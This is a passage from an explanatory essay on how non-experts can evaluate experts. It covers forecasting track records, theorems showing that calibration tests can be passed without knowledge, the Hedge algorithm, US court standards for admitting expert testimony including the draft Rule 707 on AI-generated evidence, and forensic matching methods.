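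In one version, the scientists learn only from their own tosses. In the other, they also move their opinions towards those of colleagues with the best records. Over 600 runs, this made the community less accurate, although one would expect it to help. It also weakened the link between how widely the others consulted a scientist and how accurate she was.

Huang's explanation is that some scientists have good early records through luck. Others adopt their opinions, including their mistakes, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, little difference between the scientists remains.

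When the scientists ignored one another's records for the first 50 rounds, they became much more accurate once they started using them. Having half the scientists choose whom to listen to at random also helped, but less. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, because scientists can't always wait and nobody wants to be the one who listens to colleagues with bad records.

Huang contrasts this very simple model with one by Bruner and Holman (2022), in which scientists learn more gradually whom to consult and the community does well. The simple model also doesn't show that a juror would do any harm by reading two experts' records, since she isn't a member of the community and the experts won't change their opinions because she looked them up. But Goldman suggested that novices could trust people whom proven experts recommend, and those recommendations may reflect an early run of luck.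 A novice should ask how long an expert's record was when others started listening to that expert.

### Fields with no usable record

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals that researchers have studied. Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to explicit predictions and quick feedback, which also give outsiders a long record to check. Many experts work on questions that provide neither.

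Some outcomes come too late to help a novice judge a forecaster. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. They had to wait until 2022 for the last of the 25-year forecasts. Some forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 100 years, and nobody can finish scoring those estimates until 2097. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so a novice couldn't have used a good record on one to decide whom to trust on the other. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think.

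Some outcomes are too rare for a track record to show which expert is right. Suppose one expert puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. If the first is right, the record would take about 210 years on average to favour her by 20 to 1, and if the second is right, it would take about 440 years to favour the second by the same odds.

Some outcomes never become known because they concern what would have happened if people had acted differently. In the opening chapter of his book (excerpted on AbeBooks), Tetlock asks whether Harry Truman was right to drop atomic bombs on Japan. The answer depends partly on how soon Japan would have surrendered if its officials had watched a demonstration blast instead, and partly on moral judgments that no event could settle. Economists who disagree about whether a tax cut prevented a recession have a similar problem, because they can't observe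 the same year without the tax cut.

The toxicologists' dispute is also about what would have happened without exposure to the solvents. Goldman points out that a juror cannot look up the witnesses' records, but even if she could, she would learn little about this kind of question. She might find out how often earlier juries had sided with each witness. That would show her which toxicologist other novices had believed, but not whether the solvents had made anyone ill.

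## How someone without knowledge can pass a test of their record

A swindler sends a stock-market newsletter to 1,024 people. Half of the copies predict that the market will rise next week, and half predict that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 people who saw the correct prediction, splits them in half the same way, and continues like this each week. After ten weeks, one woman has seen ten correct predictions in a row, and the swindler asks her to pay for the eleventh.

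Each prediction was clear, came before the outcome and concerned something she could check. But she doesn't know how many people were on the mailing list at the start, and without that number she can learn little from the record.

Likelihood ratios show how little a perfect record proves. An honest forecaster who is right 80% of the time would get ten in a row about 11% of the time. The swindler had one chance in 1,024 of leaving this particular woman with a perfect record, so she was about 110 times as likely to get one from the honest forecaster. However, if there are a thousand swindlers and lucky guessers for every forecaster that good, the odds are still about 9 to 1 that hers is a swindler or a lucky guesser. A journalist who interviews whichever subscriber has the best record should be even more suspicious. For the journalist, a perfect record is evidence of fraud, because the swindler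 always produces one, while the honest forecaster, who sends everyone the same letter, does so only 11% of the time.

Selection can mislead people even if nobody cheats. If 1,000 people enter a contest and each answers 20 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right. Forecasting contests usually rank people by scoring their forecasts against what actually happened. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) criticises this as an inefficient way to find the best forecasters, because outcomes are so noisy.

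A person can also look skilled for years by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) mention fund managers who use derivatives to hide a small chance of a huge loss. If the chance of that loss is 1% a month, a manager who knows nothing has a 55% chance of avoiding it for five years.

These tricks eventually fail, because the swindler runs out of subscribers and the fund manager runs into a crash. But someone tested only on calibration can keep passing forever without knowing anything.

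### How to be calibrated about anything

Suppose a forecaster who knows no meteorology announces the chance of rain every day, and remembers her past forecasts and the weather that followed. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that if she can choose her forecasts partly at random, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, on any sequence of wet and dry days.

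A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can't guarantee that she will pass by using a fixed rule. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a case where she fails because it rains whenever her forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. It rains every time she says 30%, for example, and every number she uses is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however long she continues. Real weather does not respond to forecasts, but anyone who knew her rule could write out this sequence in advance, so her rule fails on at least one sequence.

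If she rolls a die before speaking, nobody can write out that sequence, because nobody knows what she will say. She still has to choose what to randomise between. Foster and Hart have her keep a tally for each number $x$ that she uses:

$$G(x) = r(x) - x\,n(x)$$

Here $n(x)$ is the number of days on which she said $x$, and $r(x)$ is how many of those days were rainy. Suppose she has announced 60% on 50 days and it rained on 33 of them, three more than the 30 expected. She has announced 70% on 40 days and it rained on 26 of them, two fewer than the 28 expected. So her 60% forecasts have been too low and her 70% forecasts too high.

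Tomorrow she says 60% with probability 0.4 and 70% with probability 0.6. She picks these probabilities because they make the two errors cancel: $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0$. Rain would make her record at 60% worse and her record at 70% better, and a dry day would do the reverse. To measure the net effect, add up the squares of all her tallies. Half the expected change in that sum is roughly

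$$\text{rain:}\quad 0.4(3)(1-0.6) + 0.6(-2)(1-0.7) = 0.12$$

$$\text{dry:}\quad 0.4(3)(0-0.6) + 0.6(-2)(0-0.7) = 0.12$$

The weather makes no difference. The 0.12 is $0.4 \times 3$ multiplied by 0.1, the distance between 60% and 70%, which is why she randomises between neighbours. If the same tallies had belonged to 20% and 90%, the change would have been seven times as large. By using a finer scale she can make it as small as she likes. (The approximation leaves out at most 1 per day. That doesn't matter in the long run, because the sum grows with the square of the number of days if she is badly calibrated.)

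If one of her numbers has a tally of exactly zero, she says that one. Otherwise, she can always find two suitable neighbours. A forecast of 0% can't have been too high and a forecast of 100% can't have been too low, so somewhere between them her numbers must go from too low to too high.

With a slightly different tally, Foster and Hart reduce her average error to half a step on the scale, or 5 percentage points if she uses multiples of 10%. They call the method "backcasting" because she is repairing her past record rather than predicting anything. It can be slow. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026), Foster and Vohra originally guaranteed that total error over $T$ days grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The average error then shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting it to a tenth could take a thousand times as many days.

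Foster and Hart suggest that this may make well-calibrated forecasters, such as Tetlock's superforecasters and the election and sports site FiveThirtyEight, somewhat less mysterious. FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance to 107,962 events, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart say only that calibration is so easy to achieve that we shouldn't be surprised to see it. They don't think these forecasters are deliberately balancing their errors.

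A novice might ask for a good Brier score instead. As Foster and Hart (2023) point out, if it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% is calibrated but scores 0.25, while someone who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% scores 0. But the novice doesn't know what score to demand. If rain were as random as a fair coin toss, even a forecaster who knew the true probability would average 0.25. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra therefore recommend using scores like this to compare two forecasters, not to decide whether a single forecaster knows the truth.

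### Harder tests

A tester could add more checks, for example by looking separately at Mondays, or at days that follow two wet ones. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this won't solve the problem. His result covers every test that meets these conditions:

- The tester reaches a verdict after a finite number of days, using only the announced forecasts and the weather.
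- Anyone who announces the true probabilities is very likely to pass, say 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomise.

Somebody who knows nothing about the weather can then also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

The proof treats the test as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. If the opponent had to reveal his method first, including the probabilities behind any random choices, she could calculate the true chance of rain each day and announce it, so she would pass 95% of the time. A minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that she can do equally well without knowing his method if she can randomise. The argument proves that such a strategy exists but doesn't specify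 it.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass with almost the same probability when the tester has no time limit for collecting data before rejecting anyone. Some tests are easy enough to pass without randomising. If the tester only compares his average forecast with how often it rained, he can say 100% whenever his average has been too low and 0% whenever it has been too high.

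The tester can prevent this by asking for more than a daily forecast. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) require the expert to provide a complete theory at the start, giving the chance of rain after every possible history. The tester can then use what the theory implies about weather that never occurred, and no method of inventing theories will pass on every sequence. But Foster and Vohra warn that such tests may take an extremely long time to catch an ignorant forecaster. Few human experts could write down such a theory, although someone could run a forecasting program on invented histories.

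Another way around this problem is to drop the guarantee that a true expert will pass whatever the truth is. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing generally works if the tester has some prior beliefs about how the world might behave and accepts a risk of failing a true expert that is small according to those beliefs. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, get a workable test by considering only processes in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. These assumptions are reasonable for drawing balls from an urn but harder to defend for inflation or wars, where a novice is most likely to want an expert.

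These theorems don't imply that most forecasters with good records are frauds. How much a novice should worry depends on how many ignorant forecasters know the test and are trying to beat it. Suppose informed forecasters pass 95% of the time and ignorant ones who answer honestly pass 5% of the time. An informed forecaster is then 19 times as likely to pass as an ignorant one. If half of the ignorant forecasters learn to pass as often as the informed ones, that ratio falls to 1.9. Fining people who fail won't deter those forecasters if they are paid enough to take part, because they expect to pass.

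### Rivals who give each other away

An impostor finds it much harder to pass a test when someone who knows the truth is also forecasting. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the experts give. In their example, one expert puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% in the same months that another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if this keeps happening, at least one of them must fail the test.

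The same check works against the forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every other day. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated when judged alone. But it always rains on the days when his rival says 100%, so his 50% is too low on those days.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others say. An ignorant expert competing with her will fail for all but a small set of possible truths. "Small" is meant here in a topological sense, which doesn't translate directly into a probability.

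*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a simpler test, a running likelihood ratio between two forecasters, which works like building a reputation. If one forecaster says the chance of rain is 70% and the other says 50%, rain multiplies the ratio in the first one's favor by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the novice can identify her within a fixed time, to any degree of confidence, unless the other's forecasts stay close to hers. In that case, it hardly matters whom the novice believes.

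Both methods need someone in the comparison who knows the truth. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni about tests meant to pick out a forecaster who knows the truth. If none of the forecasters knows it, they can all pass with false forecasts, without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that two ignorant experts will almost never pass together, but it also fails some true experts. An impostor who knows exactly how his rival makes her forecasts can also prepare for the test by treating her as part of it. A novice should therefore prefer experts who commit to their forecasts before seeing each other's.

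### Tests that are too hard to cheat on

Sandroni's ignorant forecaster has unlimited computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) drops this assumption and describes a test that reads wet and dry days as ones and zeros, which spell out a number followed by a list of its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is correct and she gave it a very low probability once the number was known. Someone who announces true probabilities will rarely fail, because truly improbable events rarely happen.

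An ignorant forecaster who could pass the test on every sequence would need to give a reasonable probability to the correct factors of any number, so anyone could use her forecasts to factor it. Much commercial encryption relies on large numbers being impractical to factor. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that the forecaster would need computing resources that "beggar belief".

This is a good answer to Sandroni's theorem, but it gives a novice little protection. Weather outcomes don't encode prime factors, and the tests people actually use are far easier to pass without knowledge. The forecaster who balanced 60% against 70% could do it by keeping notes and rolling a die.

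### Following several experts at once

A novice who has several experts and finds out after each decision how well each of them did can make good use of them without working out who is knowledgeable. Imagine a farmer who hears ten forecasters predict rain or no rain every evening for 1,000 days. She can use a method called multiplicative weights, or Hedge:

1. She gives each forecaster a weight of 1.
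2. Each evening she picks one at random, with a probability proportional to that forecaster's weight, and follows the advice.
3. The next day she gives each forecaster a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1. Here it is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.
4. She multiplies each forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$ and returns to step 2.

The number $\eta$ controls how fast she reacts. For $N$ experts and $T$ rounds, a good choice is $\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which for her is about 0.136. With that value, each mistake reduces a forecaster's weight by about 13%. A forecaster with ten more mistakes than a colleague has about a quarter of the colleague's weight, and one with fifty more has about a thousandth.

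Her regret is the difference between her own total loss and that of the expert who turns out to have been best. On average it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With ten forecasters and 1,000 days, this is at most about 34 extra mistakes, or 3.4 per hundred days. If the best forecaster is wrong on 200 days, the novice should expect to be wrong on no more than about 234, even though she didn't know at the start which forecaster was best.

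To see why, follow the total of all the weights, which starts at $N$. If the best expert's total loss is $L^*$, his final weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the total can't be less than that. But the total also shrinks whenever the farmer expects to lose, because she loses most when the heavily weighted forecasters are wrong. If her expected losses add up to $L$, the final total is at most $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$. Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives

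$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Her choice of $\eta$ makes the two terms on the right equal, at about 17 each. The argument doesn't assume that the forecasters are honest or independent, or that the weather follows any pattern. The farmer may also do better than the bound. *U-Calibration* (2023) notes that someone using Hedge does nearly as well as the best option if the best option doesn't change too often.

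The $\ln N$ term makes the bound larger when the pool is larger, but it rises slowly. With 100 forecasters instead of ten, the farmer's maximum regret goes from 34 to 48. A short record from a large pool is still worthless, though. The swindler's newsletter was in effect a pool of 1,024 forecasters observed for ten rounds, and there the bound is 5.9 extra mistakes, which is more than the five mistakes expected from flipping a coin.

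Step 3 requires the farmer to learn the outcome, so the method can't help the juror in the solvent case, who never learns it. It also can't help with a single irreversible decision, such as whether to have an operation, because with ten experts and one round the bound is 1.07, more than the largest possible loss.

The bound also limits the farmer's errors only relative to those of her best expert. If the best of her ten forecasters is wrong on 480 days out of 1,000, the method may leave her wrong on 514, while tossing a coin would leave her wrong on about 500.

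## How courts decide which experts may testify

Before the juror hears either toxicologist, a judge has to decide whether they may testify, which lawyers call gatekeeping. The judge can read the experts' reports, question them at a hearing and take weeks to think, none of which the juror can do. But few judges have studied chemistry since school, so the judge is usually a novice too.

A judge's decision about whether an expert may testify often ends the case. When a worker sues a factory, claiming that a solvent caused his disease, he needs a toxicologist to show the link. If the judge excludes that toxicologist, the worker has no evidence of causation and loses without a trial. The factory could lose its own toxicologist and still argue that the worker hasn't proved his claim. Strict rules for admitting experts are therefore hardest on the party with the burden of proof.

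### From Frye to Daubert

In the early 1920s James Alphonso Frye stood trial in Washington for a murder he had confessed to, a confession he later retracted. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) describes how the psychologist William Moulton Marston, who believed he could detect lies from changes in blood pressure, became involved in the case. Frye's lawyers wanted Marston to tell the jury the result of Frye's test, but the trial judge refused to allow it. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision because the test had not won "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

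A judge who applies this test relies on agreement among experts, so the result depends on which experts he counts. The judges in Frye's case looked to physiologists and psychologists. If they had looked to people who gave lie-detector tests for a living, they might have found the method widely accepted. The Frye test also keeps out sound methods that are too new for most specialists to have an opinion about. Some states, including New York, still use it.

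Seventy years later, the Supreme Court dropped the general acceptance test for federal trials. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Blackmun, 1993) concerned two children with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. Credentials could not settle the matter, since one of the eight had a doctorate in statistics from Berkeley and ran the section of California's health department that investigated the causes of birth defects.

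The lower courts had excluded the families' experts for lack of general acceptance. Blackmun held that the federal rules of evidence did not require it. A trial judge should instead decide whether the expert's method is reliable and fits the case, and he suggested four things to consider. When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, Judge Alex Kozinski added another in 1995. Most of them correspond to evidence that Goldman thinks any novice can use:

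| What the judge considers | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
| Whether the theory can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it | Shows whether a track record is possible |
| Peer review and publication | Endorsement by other experts |
| The method's error rate, and any standards for using it | The method's track record |
| General acceptance | Agreement among experts |
| Whether the experts did the research only for the lawsuit (Kozinski) | Interests |

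How well an expert answers her opponent is missing from the table because Blackmun left that to cross-examination at the trial.

The error rate is potentially the most useful item, but measuring it requires testing the method on cases with known answers. This is possible for a blood test that detects a solvent, but not for toxicologists' opinions about what caused one man's liver disease. In disputes like the juror's, the judge must therefore rely mostly on publication and acceptance.

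Kozinski excluded the families' experts again, partly with a piece of arithmetic that a judge can do without scientific training. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 babies have a certain defect, and that the figure is 15 in every 1,000 when the mother took a drug. If the drug explains the difference, it caused 5 of those 15 cases, so the probability that it caused any particular one is a third. If the drug multiplies the risk by $R$, the probability is

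$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

which is above 50% only when $R$ is above 2. Since the families had to show that the drug more likely than not caused the defects, Kozinski wanted evidence that it more than doubled the risk. (The formula assumes that the drug never causes a defect in a baby who would have had one anyway. If it sometimes does, the true probability is higher.)

### Gaps, tyres and the burden of proof

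The Supreme Court returned to the subject twice in the 1990s. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, the same chemicals as in Cooper and colleagues' mock trial. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too big, even when the data are sound.

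Appeal courts can overturn a trial judge's decision about an expert only for an abuse of discretion, which is hard to show. Two judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same toxicologist and the same studies, and both decisions can survive an appeal.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended judges' gatekeeping role from scientists to every kind of expert. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an engineer who had examined the tyre by sight and touch blamed a defect. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. It held that judges need not use all of the *Daubert* factors but should expect an expert to be as careful in court as specialists are in their ordinary work. Justice Stephen Breyer added that general acceptance does not show that testimony is reliable when the whole discipline is unreliable, as astrology is. But a judge can apply this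 advice only if he already knows that the discipline is unreliable.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury, that her testimony rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that her opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must show that these requirements are more likely than not met. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved, which the jury decides.

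The difference can decide a case. A judge might think there is a 40% chance that the toxicologist's method is reliable, but accept that a reasonable juror could disagree. He would let her testify under the lax reading but must exclude her under the amended rule.

### How hard should a judge look?

The litigation over Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US), is a current test of how courts decide which experts may testify. Hundreds of families claimed that taking the drug during pregnancy had caused their children's autism or ADHD. In December 2023 Judge Denise Cote excluded all five of their experts on causation, including the epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli, who has since become dean of Harvard's school of public health.

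Cote had read the studies closely. She objected that the experts had pooled research on autism with research on ADHD, which let them pass over inconsistent results for each condition. She also objected that they had not dealt properly with the possibility that parents' genes explained the association. The families appealed to the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

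One argument for Cote's approach is that she was looking for the kind of gap judges should look for under *Joiner*, and that a less thorough judge would have seen only a distinguished professor with a recognised method. The argument against it is that epidemiologists themselves disagree about pooling related conditions, so a judge who rules on it is assessing the science rather than using indirect evidence, which novices are supposed to be unable to do. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a judge can't decide whether the professor ignored the studies that went against him, which sounds like a question about honesty, without deciding which studies mattered.

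### Can judges do it?

In his partial dissent in *Daubert*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that other judges wouldn't either. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges, found that he was right. The great majority supported gatekeeping, and most said that falsifiability and error rates were useful to consider. But when asked how they would apply them, only about one judge in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few clearly understood error rates. Judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, where they only need to know what other people think.

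In 2000, Kovera and McAuliff tested whether judges can recognise bad research, which they might do even if they can't define falsifiability. They sent Florida judges a description of a psychologist's study that was either sound or had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one. If that is typical, a judge's decision to let an expert testify is about equally likely whether the research is sound or flawed (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and jurors who take it as a sign of quality, as some do in experiments, are mistaken.

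Judges became stricter after *Daubert*. Krafka and colleagues (2002) report that 25% of federal judges surveyed in 1991 had limited or excluded some expert evidence in their latest civil trial, compared with 41% of those surveyed in 1998. Dixon and Gill, who examined 399 federal opinions for the research organisation RAND in 2001, found that the share of challenged evidence that judges excluded rose for a few years and then fell. Lawyers may have stopped offering their weakest experts, or stopped challenging the strongest. We can't tell from exclusion rates which of these happened, or whether judges became better at distinguishing good experts from bad ones.

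*Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) compared the two tests by looking at how often companies moved cases from state to federal court. A company sued in a state court can often do this if the parties come from different states. If federal judges using *Daubert* are harder on plaintiffs' experts, companies should move more cases out of states that use *Frye*, and fewer after a state switches to *Daubert*. Cheng and Yoon found no such difference. They suggest that *Daubert* may have made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, whichever test their state uses. Alternatively, companies may choose courts mainly for other reasons, such as the jurors they expect to get.

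### Is it fair to let novices choose?

Brewer's complaint about demeanour is part of a larger argument in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). A court that takes away somebody's money or freedom owes them a decision that isn't arbitrary, and Brewer applies this to the reasoning as well as the procedure. A juror who believes one scientist over another without good grounds has decided arbitrarily, even if she happens to be right.

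Brewer considers four ways a non-expert might get good grounds for believing one expert over another. She could assess the science, but she lacks the training. She could look for general faults such as contradictions, but competent experts on both sides will usually avoid them. She could judge the experts by their demeanour, but lawyers can pay for a convincing one. She could compare credentials, but both experts have them. Judges who decide on admissibility face the same problems. Brewer concludes that the person deciding the case must have both the legal authority to decide it and enough scientific competence to understand the evidence, which he calls wearing "two hats".

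Brewer seems too quick to treat weak grounds as no grounds. The lopsided exchange between the toxicologists gave the juror a 62% chance of picking the right one. Over a hundred such trials, she would be right about 62 times, compared with about 50 if she tossed a coin. That is a poor record for a court, but her choices aren't arbitrary. And when she has no idea whom to believe, she can apply the burden of proof, a rule that both sides knew beforehand. Brewer can fairly answer that this rule protects the factory only if she realizes that she has no idea.

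American constitutional law also demands less than Brewer does. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decided what process the government owes a person by weighing the interests at stake, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost. Under that test, Brewer would have to show that scientifically trained judges make noticeably fewer mistakes. Germany's Federal Patent Court uses technically trained judges, but patents arrive already sorted by technology. A chemist who is the ideal judge for the solvent case would be a novice in a case about a bridge. Even in her own field, she might belong to one of the rival schools, and neither side could cross-examine her about it.

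Allen and Miller proposed instead, in *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), that experts should teach jurors enough to judge the issue rather than ask for deference. This can work for a missing control group, which takes a few minutes to explain, but seems unlikely to work for a dispute that would take years of studying toxicology to follow.

### Other ways of hearing experts

Federal judges can appoint their own expert, whom neither side has hired, but they rarely do. In a 1993 survey by Cecil and Willging for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, about four in five judges had never appointed one. Many said they had never had a case that needed one, and some did not want to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice. So a court-appointed expert more or less decides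 the scientific question, and the judge, who is a novice, still has to choose whom to appoint. One answer is to appoint several experts from different fields. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue.

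Since 1999, English civil courts have been able to order the two sides to use a single joint expert. A government review two years later concluded that this had worked well and had probably encouraged earlier settlements. A joint expert suits questions with a fairly standard answer, such as what a damaged roof will cost to repair. Where specialists disagree, relying on one expert hides the disagreement from the judge, who then has no reason to doubt what she is told. A party unhappy with the joint report can ask permission to call another expert.

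Australian courts instead have the experts meet without the lawyers, write down where they agree and disagree, and then testify side by side, answering the judge and questioning each other. Lawyers call this the "hot tub". The factory's toxicologist in the solvent trial may have had a good reply about skin absorption that his lawyer forgot to ask for, and in a hot tub he could have given it anyway. The other toxicologist could also have raised objections that a lawyer might miss, which makes coached answers less useful. However, a confident expert can still talk over a shy one. When Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, most of its members liked it and found the experts easier to compare. That is some evidence that it makes a novice's job easier, but nobody checked whether the decisions were more often correct.

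Judges can also try to learn some science. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which has chapters on subjects such as statistics, epidemiology and toxicology. The fourth edition appeared at the end of 2025 with a new chapter on climate science. Republican state attorneys general objected that the chapter took sides on questions that courts were still deciding, and in February 2026 the Center removed it from its version. The National Academies kept it in theirs. A judge would need to know some climate science to choose well between the two bodies when judging whether the chapter is reliable.

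### Machine evidence without an expert

All these arrangements depend on having an expert to question. Suppose instead that the worker's lawyer runs the air readings and medical records through an AI program, and a paralegal tells the jury that the program calculated an 83% probability that the solvent was to blame. A toxicologist who relied on the program would have to satisfy Rule 702, but it isn't clear that the paralegal would, because she gives no opinion of her own.

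Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. In 2025 the committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence presented without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human would count as expert testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that members were not committed to the idea and voted to publish the draft mainly to hear what others thought. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it.

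Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover faxes and emails. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics worried that it would show lawyers how to get AI evidence admitted without an expert.

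The Justice Department thought the rule would solve a problem that hardly existed. A witness in the hearing papers published by U.S. Courts (2026) searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and found none. Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing AI evidence of this kind. They distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from software that analyzes those contents to infer who the owner's key contacts are. Civil and criminal litigators also warned that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If so, a search of reported cases would miss much of it, because judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged.

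The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and would require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

According to the draft note that accompanies the rule, judges should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain, but an expert could overcome the problem by describing how the system was trained and showing that it rarely makes mistakes. The tests should resemble the case at hand, and judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. A face-recognition program could meet these conditions, since testers can try it on photographs of people whose identities they know.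 The program that produced the 83% figure could not meet them, because nobody has a set of liver disease cases with known causes to test it on.

Evidence that passes would still be awkward at trial, because the judge would have heard from an expert but the jury might not, and the other side would have nobody to cross-examine. The note suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a group concerned with civil litigation, asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence unless an expert testifies.

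On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 and to discuss the revised draft with technologists and litigators in the autumn. In June its parent committee approved other evidence amendments for public comment, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) lists only Rules 104 and 902. Rule 707 remains a draft, and the autumn meeting was set for October 15 in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law calculated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that no version could take effect for more than three years.

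For now, the judge decides whether to admit the paralegal's 83% figure. The Justice Department says that judges can already require an expert under their general power to control how lawyers present evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor who helped develop the rule, points out that judges can also let a lay witness present a program's conclusions without applying Rule 702.

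## Forensic methods that courts trusted before they were tested

When the Supreme Court decided *Daubert* in 1993, American courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for over eighty years. They also accepted experts who linked defendants to crimes by comparing hairs, bullets or bite marks. Hardly anyone had measured how often these experts were wrong. Judges mostly kept admitting them after the decision, and a novice who checked them with the usual indirect cues would have found little to object to.

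### What a match requires

In each of these methods, an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a known source and decides whether both came from that source. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes how the FBI does this with fingerprints. The examiner first studies the print from the scene, which is often smudged and partial. She marks the places where ridges end or split, then looks for the same features in the same positions on the suspect's print. She can report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, and a second examiner checks every identification.

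Firearms examiners first compare features that every gun of a given type shares, such as calibre, and then the fine scratches that a particular gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Hair examiners compare features such as colour and pigment under a microscope. Forensic dentists compare a suspect's front teeth with marks on a victim's skin.

A resemblance alone doesn't show that the suspect left the trace. We also need to know how often traces from different sources look that similar. If prints from the same finger agree this well 90% of the time, and prints from different fingers do so one time in 10,000, the match has a likelihood ratio of 9,000. Without the second figure, we can't tell how strong the evidence is.

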